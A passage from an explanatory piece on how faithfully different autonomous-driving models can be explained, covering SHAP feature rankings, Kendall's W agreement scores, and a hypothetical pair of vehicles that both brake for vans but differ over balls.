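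The researchers then used SHAP values to rank about 40 features, such as an object's distance and motion, by their influence on each model. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models produce the same order and 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks. When the models had identified the object that human annotators considered relevant, it rose only to 0.40 and 0.14.

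These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement from a passenger's point of view. They cover the whole ranking, including features that hardly matter, and the models' rankings matched much more closely for the few most influential features. The study also compared features rather than objects, so two models could count as disagreeing when one ranked a pedestrian's distance highest and the other ranked the same pedestrian's direction of movement highest.

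Different explanations can all be faithful, each to its own model. In Case B, a vehicle that follows the full rule brakes for vans and balls, but another vehicle might have learned to brake only for vans. A ball appears without a van on only 5 drives out of 100, so the second vehicle would act correctly on the other 95 and just meet the 95% standard. When a van and a ball are both present, both vehicles brake, and "it braked for the van" could be a true explanation for either. Erasing the van distinguishes them, because the vehicle with the full rule still brakes and the other drives on towards the ball.
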